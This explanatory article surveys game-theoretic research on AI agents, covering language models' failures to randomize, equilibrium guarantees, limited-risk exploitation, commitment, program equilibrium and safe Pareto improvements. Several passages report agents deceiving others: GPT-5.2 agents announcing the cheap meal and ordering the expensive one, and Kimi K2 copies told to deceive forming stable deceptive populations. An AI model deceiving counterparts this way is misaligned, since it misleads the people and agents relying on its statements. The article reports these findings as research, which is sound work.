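Bin Tareaf tested for recall by changing a familiar game so that the familiar answer became wrong. In the altered ultimatum game, refusing an offer earned the responder 40 points out of 100 instead of nothing, so a selfish responder should refuse anything below 40 and accept anything above. Only a small version of DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model in the study, put its limit in the right place. Qwen3-32B refused offers up to 30 and accepted 33 and 37, which is about where people set their limit in the normal game. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in every game, even offers of 10 when refusing would have earned it 40, which is neither fair nor selfish.

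That consistency also distinguishes models from people. A human population includes free riders, conditional cooperators and people who give regardless of what others do, while copies of one model tend to behave alike, so even a model that matched the human average would be a poor stand-in for a group of people. In the study by de Melo and colleagues, whether the opponent was generous or extortionate accounted for 18% of the variation in people's cooperation after allowing for the other factors, compared with 32 to 96% for the models.

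A model's play can match a benchmark by accident. In Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's experiment, Llama-3-8B cooperated in only 2% of rounds under the standard wording, so it looked like an almost perfect equilibrium player. When the researchers presented the same payoffs as a neutral task but kept the action names Cooperate and Defect, it cooperated in about half the rounds. They then generated 48 random games with neutral labels, so that the models had nothing familiar to recall. Llama-3-8B came close to an equilibrium in 8% of these games, and the best of the four models did so in 42%.

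Ferraz and colleagues found a hidden difference of this kind between the base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5, which made almost identical choices. Both versions had an internal signal of how strongly the payoffs favored an action. After the researchers accounted for the payoffs themselves, variations in that signal helped predict the choice only in the tuned version.

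## What equilibrium play guarantees and where the guarantee ends

Advocates of equilibrium play claim that opponents cannot exploit an agent that plays this way and that others can predict what it will do. The claim about exploitation is a theorem for two-player zero-sum games, but the theorem does not apply to general-sum games, where agents will do most of their work. The claim about prediction is weaker when a game has more than one equilibrium, as many do.

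### The guarantee in zero-sum games

John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem in 1928. It covers games with two players, finitely many actions and payoffs that sum to zero, and it allows mixed strategies, in which a player chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities. (A pure strategy always picks the same action.) Let u(x, y) be the first player's average payoff when that player uses strategy x and the opponent uses y. Then

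max over x of [min over y of u(x, y)] = min over y of [max over x of u(x, y)] = v

On the left, the first player commits to a strategy and the opponent, who knows it, chooses the reply that most reduces the first player's payoff. On the right, the opponent commits and the first player replies. The theorem shows that the first player loses nothing by committing openly if players can randomize. The number v is the value of the game. An equilibrium strategy earns the first player at least v on average against any opponent, even one who has read the agent's code, as long as the opponent cannot see the random draws in advance.

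A strategy's exploitability is how much more an opponent who knows the strategy can gain against it than they would get at equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy has zero exploitability.

Take rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. The value is 0. Suppose one player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each:

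| Opponent always plays | Rock-heavy player's average | Equilibrium player's average |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 | 0 |
| Paper | 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25 | 0 |
| Scissors | 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 | 0 |

An opponent who notices the habit can play paper and win an average of 0.25 a round. Nobody can exploit the equilibrium player this way, because that player chooses each move a third of the time. But the equilibrium player also only breaks even on average against the rock-heavy player. To win the 0.25, a player has to lean toward paper, and a player who always plays paper loses a point a round to anyone who switches to scissors.

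In poker, equilibrium play wins some money from weak opponents, because some mistakes lose money against any sound strategy, but it misses most of what could be won from them. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, ran a near-equilibrium program against seven others at two-player Texas hold'em. It lost to none of them. Against the weakest, it won 93 thousandths of a small bet per hand, while a strategy computed for that opponent won 2,170 thousandths. For comparison, a player who folds every hand loses 750 thousandths.

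### Models that know the mix and don't play it

The guarantee protects only an agent that really does randomize, and language models are bad at this. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested six models on asymmetric matching pennies, where a player called Row wants to match the other's choice and a player called Column wants to mismatch. Payoffs are multiples of a base prize, with Row's first:

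| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | k, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Row plays Bottom | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

In equilibrium, Row plays Top half the time, because that makes Left and Right pay Column the same. Column plays Left with probability 1/k, which makes Top and Bottom equally good for Row. So when k rises from 2 to 8, Column's equilibrium strategy changes but Row's doesn't, even though Row's prize for matching on Top quadruples. The game is equivalent to a zero-sum game only at k = 2, where the two prizes always add up to 3. But at any k, Column can profit if Row plays Top more than half the time.

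Three of the models were open-weight (Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) and three were commercial (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash). None of the commercial models was its developer's strongest. With reasoning on and k at 8, the six models chose Top between 95% and 99.7% of the time. People make the same mistake. When the economists Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt ran a game with these proportions in 2001, 96% of people chose Top. A Column player who knows that Row usually plays Top can always play Right and average at least 1.95 base prizes a game, 30% more than the equilibrium 1.5.

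At k = 2, the models nearly always picked whichever action was listed first. Gemma 4 did so in all 1,440 of its replies, and the commercial models in 348 to 355 out of 360. Foster had listed the two actions in each order equally often, so Top still made up about half of all choices, matching the equilibrium. But an opponent who knew the order would have beaten the models almost every time. Affonso's finding that models approximate the equilibrium mix in matching pennies should therefore be read with caution, since an average near one half can come from choices that are individually easy to predict.

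Ignorance of the theory doesn't explain this. In a random sample of replies that Foster read, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 always worked out the equilibrium mix and then gave a reason to pick one action. Haiku always did the same as Column, with a few errors in working out the mix. In one reply, Gemma 4 noted that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, then wrote "But since I have to pick one," and chose Top.

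If the opponent mixes in the equilibrium proportions, both actions have the same expected payoff, so an agent making a single choice loses nothing by picking one without randomizing. But most copies of the model pick the same action. Someone who has played against one agent can then use what they learned against every other agent that runs on the same model with a similar prompt.

Foster also tested whether the models could carry out a mix without having to choose it. In this task, which had no opponent, they were told to pick one of two letters with a stated probability and otherwise pick the other. When the stated probability was a third, four of the six models never picked the letter, and the other two picked it in less than 4% of replies. Reasoning doubled Qwen3.8's average error across nine probabilities, from 9 to 18 percentage points. Foster cites several other studies in which models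 asked to sample from a distribution return its most likely value. Foster also cites a study by Alonso Silva (2025) in which models could state the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors but failed to play it.

Memory doesn't fix the problem. When the models could see their own earlier choices and had to choose each letter half the time, five of them switched letters in 80 to 99% of consecutive decisions. All 48 of Gemma 4's ten-choice sequences contained exactly five of each letter, while a fair coin would produce that split in about 12 of 48. An opponent could beat such a player by expecting a switch every time.

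When the models had a random number generator as a tool, their average errors in the stated-probability task fell from between 15 and 19 points to between 1 and 3, about what chance alone would produce. In the game, however, the models could decide whether to use the tool. Haiku nearly always used it and Luna usually did, and Foster could no longer detect any gain for an opponent who had studied them. Gemma 4 used it in 98% of decisions at k = 2 but in only 7% at higher k, where Row's larger prize made one action look attractive. Against Gemma 4, Qwen3.8, Gemini and Nemotron, an opponent who had studied them could still earn about 4 to 14% more than in equilibrium.

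So a principal who wants the zero-sum guarantee shouldn't rely on the model to provide it. When the right probabilities are known, Foster suggests telling the model to use them and giving it a randomizer. Having ordinary software make the draw and choose the action would be even safer.

### When both sides can gain

Outside zero-sum games, an agent can be impossible to exploit and still do badly. Here is what three strategies earn over ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0:

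| Strategy | Against a constant defector | Against tit-for-tat | Against an unconditional cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant defection (equilibrium) | 10 | 14 | 50 |
| Tit-for-tat | 9 | 30 | 30 |
| Unconditional cooperation | 0 | 30 | 30 |

Constant defection guarantees at least 1 a round against any opponent. But over ten rounds, two agents that always defect earn 10 each, while two that play tit-for-tat earn 30 each.

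Tit-for-tat gives up very little safety because it answers defection with defection. Against a constant defector it loses the first round, defects from then on and ends with 9 points, one less than constant defection would have earned. An unconditional cooperator in the same position ends with 0, while the defector earns 50. Cooperating regardless of what the other side does is therefore the strategy open to exploitation, and people do take advantage of machines that cooperate in this way.

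After each defection, tit-for-tat defects until the opponent cooperates again. The rounds in which only the opponent defects can therefore outnumber those in which only tit-for-tat defects by at most one, so the opponent can never finish more than 5 points ahead, however long the game lasts.

The usual measure of exploitability gives an odd result here, because it rates tit-for-tat as highly exploitable and constant defection as not exploitable at all. An opponent who defects only in the last round against tit-for-tat earns 32, which is 22 more than in equilibrium, while the tit-for-tat player earns 27, nearly three times the equilibrium payoff. In a zero-sum game the opponent's gain equals the player's loss, but here most of that gain comes from cooperation that also benefits the player.

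Language models have produced both outcomes. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of five agents in the diner's dilemma, where a table splits the bill equally and ordering the expensive meal amounts to defecting. Five copies of GPT-5.2 settled on the expensive meal and earned the equilibrium payoff of 2.00 a round. Five copies of Llama-4-Maverick nearly always ordered the cheap meal and earned 2.99.

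Reciprocity also has a limit, since it works only when an agent meets the same partner again and recognizes it. An agent that meets a thousand strangers once each, or one stranger who keeps returning under new names, can lose the first round every time. Defection is therefore the safe choice in anonymous one-off deals with the structure of a prisoner's dilemma.

The prisoner's dilemma also makes equilibrium play look better than it is in general, because the equilibrium action guarantees a minimum payoff. In other general-sum games, equilibrium play may guarantee nothing. In the ultimatum game, for example, the equilibrium action is to offer $1, but people usually refuse that offer, which leaves the proposer with nothing.

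### Which equilibrium?

The claim that equilibrium players are predictable is in tension with the claim that they are safe. In rock-paper-scissors, equilibrium play is safe because nobody can predict the next move, and others can know only the probability of each option.

Prediction is easiest where one action is dominant. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, each agent planned its move in private, announced a move to the group and then acted. In the diner's dilemma, GPT-5.2 broke its announcements 96.7% of the time by announcing the cheap meal and ordering the expensive one, so an observer would have done far better to assume equilibrium play than to believe what the agents said. The same assumption would have failed completely with Llama-4-Maverick, which broke its announcements about as often but announced the expensive meal and ordered the cheap one.

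Another problem is that many games have several equilibria, and each player may follow a different one. This does no harm in two-player zero-sum games, because all equilibria have the same value and any equilibrium strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other. General-sum games lack this guarantee. In a version of the standard example, the battle of the sexes, two firms' agents must each choose a file format, and they have different favorites. Each earns 2 if they agree on its own favorite, 1 if they agree on the other's favorite, and 0 if they disagree.

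Agreeing on either format is an equilibrium. In a third, mixed equilibrium, each agent picks its own favorite two thirds of the time. They then agree in only 4/9 of cases and earn 2/3 each on average, which is less than either would get by agreeing to the other's favorite. If each agent plays its part in a different equilibrium, both earn nothing, so knowing that an agent plays some equilibrium strategy does not help in choosing a format.

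In a repeated version the agents could take turns, which pays 1.5 each. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had models play short repeated games with each other, with simple scripted strategies and with people. The models did well in games of the prisoner's dilemma type, where self-interested play works well, and worse in games that required coordination. The study's 2023 preprint reports that GPT-4 failed to take turns in the battle of the sexes even though it could predict a partner who was alternating. It did better when the researchers had it predict the partner's move before choosing its own. Its original failure resembles that of the models that could compute a mix but didn't play it.

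Later models varied widely in how well they coordinated. *FAIRGAME* (2025), a framework for testing AI agents with games, tested models in a repeated battle of the sexes. Every model coordinated better over the rounds. By the end, Claude 3.5 Sonnet coordinated almost perfectly and GPT-4o moderately well, while Llama 3.1 405B still mostly failed to coordinate.

Repetition also multiplies the equilibria. The folk theorem (game theorists knew the result before anybody published it) covers games with no known last round. Take any average payoffs that the players could reach together and that give each of them more than they could secure alone. If the players care enough about the future, some equilibrium produces those payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma each player can secure 1, which leaves a lot of room. With a 90% chance of another round after each one, all of these are equilibria:

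| Pattern of play | Long-run average per round |
|---|---|
| Both always defect | 1 and 1 |
| Both always cooperate | 3 and 3 |
| One always cooperates, the other alternates between cooperating and defecting | 1.5 and 4 |

Both cooperative patterns depend on the threat that if either player departs from the pattern, both will defect forever. Under full cooperation, a player who defects gains 2 points at once (5 instead of 3) and then loses 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3), so defecting is worthwhile only if the chance of another round is below 50%. The player who averages 1.5 accepts the unequal pattern because permanent defection would yield only 1 per round. In the experiments by Akata and colleagues, GPT-4 acted as though it were carrying out such a threat, never cooperating again after a single defection by its partner.

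Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, gives the strongest result in favor of predictability, a proof that agents of a certain kind end up close to an equilibrium without any special training. Each agent keeps a list of strategies that the opponent might be using and updates their probabilities after every round. It then draws one strategy according to those probabilities and plays the best response to it over the rest of the game. On a payoff scale from 0 to 1, relying on a single draw lowers its payoff by at most the probability that two independent draws would differ. As evidence accumulates, the strategies that are still plausible all have the same best response, and the loss disappears. Both agents are then responding almost optimally to accurate forecasts of each other, which puts them close to an equilibrium.

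The proof requires that the opponent's true strategy be on the list and that the game go on forever. The proof also excludes games such as rock-paper-scissors, which have no equilibrium in pure strategies. Play eventually converges, but there is no bound on how long that takes.

The guarantee also doesn't settle which equilibrium the agents reach, and Kang's experiments show why that matters. Copies of the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B played five games against each other for at least 200 rounds. Around round 200, agents using Kang's procedure always chose actions from some equilibrium. So did simpler agents that predicted the opponent's next move and responded only to that. But in the prisoner's dilemma, both mutual defection and mutual cooperation count as success by this standard.

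Kang then described one cooperative equilibrium in the prompt and told the agents to expect the opponent to follow it. Agents with the full procedure, which includes software that simulates candidate strategies, followed it at least 99.5% of the time in every game. The simpler agents never did. When the agents had to learn their own payoffs from noisy observations, those with the full procedure followed it 73 to 79% of the time. To predict whether these agents would cooperate, an outsider would have needed to know the procedure and the prompt, not just that the agents converge to equilibrium.

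All of those agents were copies of one model, so they shared its habits, but agents from different developers may have different ones. When Shi and colleagues mixed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama-4-Maverick in the same group, some models treated announcements as commitments and others as empty talk. The resulting gaps in earnings appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten.

An agent that follows a published rule can be more predictable than one committed to equilibrium play. Tit-for-tat, for example, is completely predictable to anyone who knows the rule. A convention, such as always using the buyer's file format, would solve the agents' problem above without any game theory.

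### Exploiting an opponent at limited risk

An agent in a competitive setting has options besides the equilibrium, which gains little from weak opponents, and a full best response, which is dangerous if the agent has misjudged the opponent. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) points out that an opponent can cause this misjudgment deliberately, by playing badly at first and then punishing any agent that adapts to it.

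Johanson and colleagues proposed a compromise, the restricted Nash response. Their motivating case is a player who knows an old version of an opposing program and expects the new version to play, say, 75% of hands in the same way. The method has four steps:

1. Build a model of the opponent from past play.
2. Choose a number p between 0 and 1 for how far to trust the model.
3. Set up a modified game that starts with a hidden coin flip. With probability p the opponent has to follow the model, and otherwise it plays as well as it can. The agent doesn't see how the coin lands, as *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) spells out in its version of the construction.
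4. Solve the modified game for a Nash equilibrium, and play the agent's half of it in the real game.

With p at 0 the result is an ordinary equilibrium strategy, and with p at 1 it is a best response to the model. Rock-paper-scissors shows what happens in between. If the model is the rock-heavy player from before, the solutions are:

| Trust in the model (p) | Strategy | Gain per round if the model is right | Loss per round in the worst case |
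|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | Each move a third of the time | 0 | 0 |
| Between 2/3 and 8/9 | Paper two thirds, rock one third | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Above 8/9 | Always paper | 0.25 | 1 |

At low trust, the opponent's free moves can cancel out the excess of rock, so the agent has nothing to exploit. In the middle range, the agent gets two thirds of the possible gain while taking one third of the maximum risk. It does this by dropping scissors, the one move that loses to the rock-heavy player on average, and keeping some rock to protect against scissors. A cruder compromise, playing the equilibrium two thirds of the time and paper the rest, has the same worst-case loss of 0.33 but gains only 0.08, half as much.

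This advantage is general. Johanson and colleagues proved that no strategy earns more against the model than the restricted Nash response without also being more exploitable.

In their poker experiments, full best responses were brittle. The one computed against a program called PsOpti4 beat it by 137 thousandths of a small bet per hand but lost 129 on average across the field. An equilibrium strategy easily beats the weakest program, yet every best response lost to that program except the one built for it. The researchers then computed restricted responses, setting p so that the worst-case loss was about 100. These averaged between 43 and 78 across the field, compared with 56 for the near-equilibrium program. Against the weakest program, the restricted response won 582, far less than the full best response's 2,170 but six times what equilibrium play won.

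The method needs a lot of data and can fit its model too closely to the hands it has seen, according to *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017). *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, by Johanson and Bowling, presents a successor that addresses this by setting how much the agent trusts the model separately for each situation in the game. The agent can then rely on the model where it has seen the opponent often and play cautiously elsewhere.

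Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, added a check before play. Their agent starts from the equilibrium and counts the opponent's actions. It treats a habit as real only when the statistical evidence puts it clearly outside the equilibrium range, and even then it assumes the smallest deviation that fits the data. It then computes restricted responses at increasing levels of trust in this model. Before using a response, it calculates exactly how much a perfect opponent could win against it, and discards the response if that amount exceeds the user's limit. A wrong model can therefore reduce the agent's gains, but the average loss stays within the limit.

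In Leduc hold'em, a miniature form of poker, this agent earned 6.2 times as much above the equilibrium payoff as a method that waits for conclusive evidence before adapting. Mixing the equilibrium with a best response, the crude compromise from rock-paper-scissors, overshot the budget by a factor of 13.6. In one case, a trust level of 0.5 captured 46% of the available gain with 6% of the full best response's exploitability. The exact check requires going through the whole game, so it works only for small games. In a larger version of Leduc, the agent often couldn't gather enough evidence in a short match to exploit anything.

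These methods were built for zero-sum games, but a loss budget also makes sense in general-sum games, provided it limits the agent's losses rather than the other side's gains. Over ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, constant defection guarantees at least 10 points and tit-for-tat guarantees at least 9. A principal who accepts a guarantee one point lower can let the agent play tit-for-tat. Against another agent that plays tit-for-tat, it earns 30 points, compared with 14 for constant defection.

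## Why fairness and reciprocity can earn more than maximizing payoff

Tit-for-tat earns more than constant defection in a repeated game because the other player sees how it responds and adjusts. In a one-off deal, the other player has no chance to adjust, and a payoff maximizer does best to accept even a poor final offer. But an agent that would refuse a poor offer can earn more if the other side knows this before making the offer.

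### The power to bind oneself

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. Saying that $16,000 is his limit achieves little if the seller knows it is false, so the buyer makes it true by signing an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him. The seller can then only take $16,000 or keep the house, so the buyer has gained by making his own options worse.

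The bet works only if the seller knows about it and can't undo it. Schelling points out that the seller could offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet and threaten to sell at $16,000 otherwise, which would leave the third party with nothing.

Like the bet, a bargaining agent can make a limit credible. If a board has authorized its agent to pay at most $16,000 and can't meet again for months, the agent can't go higher. An agent may also have incentives that its principal lacks. An insurance company can threaten to go to court more convincingly than the driver it insures, because it has a reputation to protect in later cases. For AI agents, this creates a trade-off, because a principal can commit only by giving up the ability to change the agent's instructions during the talks, and then has no way to correct a mistake.

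*If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (Frank, 1987) applies the idea to emotions. Blushing when you lie is embarrassing, but people can trust someone who is known to blush. The trust game shows what being trusted can be worth. A sender who knows that the receiver is selfish keeps the $10, and the receiver gets nothing. If the sender knows that the receiver will return half, sending all $10 turns it into $30, and each ends up with $15.

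In the house sale, commitment only moves money from the seller to the buyer. In the trust game, it lets both sides gain from a deal that would not otherwise happen. The case for reliable reciprocity is therefore stronger than the case for stubbornness over price.

### Delegates with other aims

In strategic delegation, a principal deliberately gives a delegate aims that differ from the principal's own. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, studied owners who choose how to reward their managers. When firms compete by deciding how much to produce, an owner gains from a manager who cares about sales as well as profit, because a rival who expects that manager to produce a lot will produce less.

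Suppose the profit on each unit is 15 minus the two firms' total output. Two managers who maximize profit produce 5 units each, and each firm earns 25. Now let each owner choose whether to make the manager value every unit sold at 3 more than the profit it brings, and let both managers see both choices. The owners' profits, with the row owner's first, are:

| | Rival's manager seeks profit | Rival's manager also values sales |
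|---|---|---|
| Own manager seeks profit | 25, 25 | 16, 28 |
| Own manager also values sales | 28, 16 | 18, 18 |

Each owner earns more by sending a delegate who values sales, whatever the rival does. The owners therefore face a prisoner's dilemma in which both send such a delegate and each earns 18, instead of the 25 each would earn if neither did.

When firms compete on price, owners distort their managers' incentives in the opposite direction, rewarding them for less than the full profit on extra sales. Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, found that the firms then behave more as if they were colluding. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, proved more generally that in almost every game, and for almost every way of distorting a player's aims, some amount of distortion raises the player's actual payoff. But the useful distortion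 may be a taste for aggression, as in the table, so none of this is a general case for fairness.

### Fair responders among selfish ones

People don't have to choose a commitment to have one. In 1992, Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced a method for finding which preferences would spread through a population if people act on their preferences but their actual earnings determine how common each preference becomes. Güth (1995) used this method in *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives* to explain why people retaliate even when the harm is already done.

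In an ultimatum game over 10 units, suppose offers must be whole numbers and the proposer cares only about money. A proposer who knows that the responder will accept any positive offer offers 1. If the proposer knows that the responder will refuse less than 4, the proposer offers 4, because keeping 6 is better than getting nothing. The fair responder earns 3 extra units by being willing to refuse, and never has to do it.

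Now suppose the proposer can't tell the types apart and knows only that a share q of responders refuse less than 4. An offer of 4 always succeeds and leaves the proposer with 6. An offer of 1 succeeds only with selfish responders, so it earns 9(1 − q) on average. The proposer offers 4 when

6 > 9(1 − q), that is, when q > 1/3

While the share of fair responders, q, is above a third, selfish responders also get 4, without having to refuse anything. But nothing keeps q above a third. If proposers occasionally offer 1 by mistake, the selfish responders accept and the fair ones refuse, so the fair ones earn slightly less and their share shrinks. Once it drops below a third, proposers offer everyone 1.

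If the proposer learns the responder's type in a share r of deals, a fair responder earns 4r on average when fair responders are rare, and a selfish one earns 1. When fair responders are common, they earn 4 and selfish ones earn 4 − 3r on average.

| What the proposer knows | Share of fair responders | Selfish responder earns | Fair responder earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every responder's type | Any | 1 | 4 |
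| Only how common each type is | Below a third | 1 | 0 |
| Only how common each type is | Above a third | 4 | 4 |
| The type in half of deals | Below a third | 1 | 2 |
| The type in half of deals | Above a third | 2.5 | 4 |

Once fairness is common, even a small chance of proposers learning a responder's type is enough to sustain it. Fairness can spread from rarity only if proposers learn the type in more than a quarter of deals.

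### Does this favour human nature or just commitment?

The main objection is that the benefit depends on others being able to observe the disposition. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) showed that when players can't observe each other's preferences, evolution leads back to the equilibria of players who care only about their own payoff. They also found that even very rare signals can upset such an equilibrium if they fully reveal a player's preferences. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, showed that signals that reveal almost nothing, however frequent, can't upset a strict equilibrium (one where any player who switched would do worse).

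The ultimatum game shows why the quality of the evidence matters. Suppose 10% of responders are fair, and proposers see the result of a test that fair responders pass 90% of the time and selfish ones 10%. Half of those who pass are fair, which is above the one-third threshold, so proposers offer 4 to everyone who passes. If the pass rates are 60% and 40%, only 14% of those who pass are fair, so proposers offer everybody 1, as they would without the test.

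When an agent turns down 2 units from a stranger who had no reason to expect a refusal, its principal loses 2 units. The agent could still earn them back if later counterparts hear of the refusal. AI agents may have an advantage here, because copies of a model tend to behave alike, so one agent's refusal is evidence about how the others will behave. But counterparts must know they are facing the same model with a similar prompt.

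A payoff maximizer that can commit could adopt the same policy as a fair agent, but it might well choose a greedier one. In the ultimatum game, if the proposer cares only about money and knows the responder will refuse less than 9, the responder gets 9. In the trust game, a receiver who can commit does best by promising to return $11 of the $30, so the sender profits by $1 and the receiver keeps $19. The argument therefore supports commitment, and human-like fairness is only one of the policies an agent could commit to.

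An agent still has reasons to commit to a moderate demand. Schelling's house buyer wins unless the seller refuses the sale out of spite, and people do turn down money out of spite. The other side may also have committed. If two agents each insist on 6 units out of 10, both get nothing. Five is the largest demand that succeeds against an identical demand, so even a selfish designer has a reason to choose an equal split. This reason is weaker when the two sides disagree about what counts as equal, for example because one has contributed more.

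### Making a disposition visible

A developer or principal can publish the rules an agent follows in bargaining, but counterparts have to believe that the deployed agent follows them. Behavioural tests can help only if they cover the agent as deployed, with its actual prompt and tools, because small changes in wording have shifted models' cooperation rates by tens of percentage points. Counterparts also need some assurance that nobody changed the agent after the test.

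Software offers a more direct way to secure cooperation. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) considers a game in which each player submits a program that can read the other's code before acting. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, both players can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Both programs then cooperate, and with the usual payoffs each player gets 3. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching, so the two programs form a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players choose programs. Tennenholtz calls this a program equilibrium.

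The same method extends the folk theorem's result from repeated games to a game played once, so it also leaves too many equilibria. Mutual defection is still one of them. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) points out that programs that ignore each other and always play an ordinary equilibrium are also in equilibrium.

Tennenholtz's program cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, so it would defect against a copy with one renamed variable. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that cooperates unconditionally with a small probability and otherwise does whatever the opponent's program would do against it. Another design, FairBot, cooperates if it can find a mathematical proof that the opponent will cooperate with it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) suggests having language models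 read the code and judge what it does, without requiring a proof.

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well models can predict a program's behavior from its code. They showed models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the programs' names, and 84% when they scrambled every name in the code. Programs that used randomness were harder to judge. Newer models would probably do better, but the test covers only one kind of partner, and someone could write a deceptive program that cooperates with that partner and defects against others.

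Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other, and each copy could read its opponent's last program before writing a new one. They told some copies to maximize payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. They then calculated which type would take over if the more successful ones spread. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a cooperative population was stable, but so was a deceptive one. In the Coin Game, where players move around a grid and lose 2 points whenever the other player takes a coin of their color, the copies told only to maximize payoff took over. Reading an opponent's code makes conditional cooperation possible, but it wasn't enough to make cooperation win in these experiments.

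These methods work for short programs. Nobody can read a language model's weights this way, so a principal who wants this transparency would have to let the model write a program that then makes the decisions.

### When both sides commit

If committing gives a bargainer an advantage, both sides will want to do it, and the one who commits first usually gets the better deal. Schelling describes two people who bargain by letter. Each offer becomes final when its author signs it. If both sign incompatible offers before the other's letter arrives, there is no sale, even though many prices would have suited both.

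Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that AI agents could get into the same trouble. An agent that cares only about consequences will give in to a commitment it has already learned of, so each agent has a reason to commit early, before it has thought carefully. In one of his examples, two agents resolve to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share, but they define a fair share using different formulas from bargaining theory. When they meet, their firmness about fairness locks them into a war, even though each is fair by its own standards.

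Making the commitments conditional may not help. In an April 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, considers two AIs that can each lock in a demand for 60% of a resource before seeing what the other has done. Each could promise to back down if the demands clash. But an AI that is known to back down encourages the other to demand more, so each may prefer to keep its demand unconditional.

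It is unclear how serious this problem is. Kokotajlo says he holds the claims in his post weakly. Threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people, but he replies that software can make drastic commitments much more easily. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that agents with artificial superintelligence (ASI) would find a way out, but its author later reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The problem's seriousness also depends a lot on whether commitments are absolute. In Dutta's *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, backing down is costly but possible, and bargainers who are familiar with each other agree immediately.

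### Safe Pareto improvements

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) proposes a remedy that doesn't require the two sides to agree on a fair split. A Pareto improvement makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. A safe one does this without anyone having to predict how the delegates would have played.

In their example, two countries both want a desert that contains oil, and each leaves the decision to a commission. A commission can send the army to demand the desert, or it can hold back:

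| | Other demands | Other holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | −3, −3 (war) | 2, 0 |
| Hold back | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The countries can agree in advance that neither commission may use an army, and that both must treat a clash of demands as if it were still worth −3. The commissions then face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same choices. But without armies, a clash actually gives each country 1 instead of −3, and no other result changes. For example, if each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time, which is the game's symmetric equilibrium, each country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1. The countries don't need to know these odds to see that the agreement helps them. Each must make its promise conditional on the other's, because a country without an army would lose the desert to one that kept its own. A program equilibrium can enforce that condition.

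This only works if the original game offers some less harmful outcome to substitute. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, extend the approach to more games by letting the parties also commit to payments. They use a version of Chicken in which two players can dare or swerve. If both dare, each gets −9; if both swerve, each gets 3; and if only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. One player can also concede, which gives that player 0 and the other 8. That player would never concede, because swerving always gives a higher payoff.

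The players agree to choose between dare and swerve on paper, and a contract then determines what they actually do. If only one chooses dare, the contract might have the other concede and receive a payment of 3, so they end up with 5 and 3 instead of 5 and 1. If both choose dare, the contract picks at random between a real crash and both swerving, with odds that give each player −2 on average. Every payoff moves halfway toward 5, which leaves the strategic problem unchanged. The players therefore have no reason to choose differently, and neither can end up worse off on average than under the original rules. In randomly generated games, payments made such improvements possible much more often than earlier methods did.

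The parties may not both agree to a scheme that makes conflict less harmful. A party may demand more when it has less to lose from conflict, just as insured people may take less care. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of an agent that would demand 50% if it knew its counterpart would not take part in the scheme, but demands 60% because it expects the scheme to make any conflict less harmful. The parties may also insist on different schemes, which recreates the original bargaining problem.

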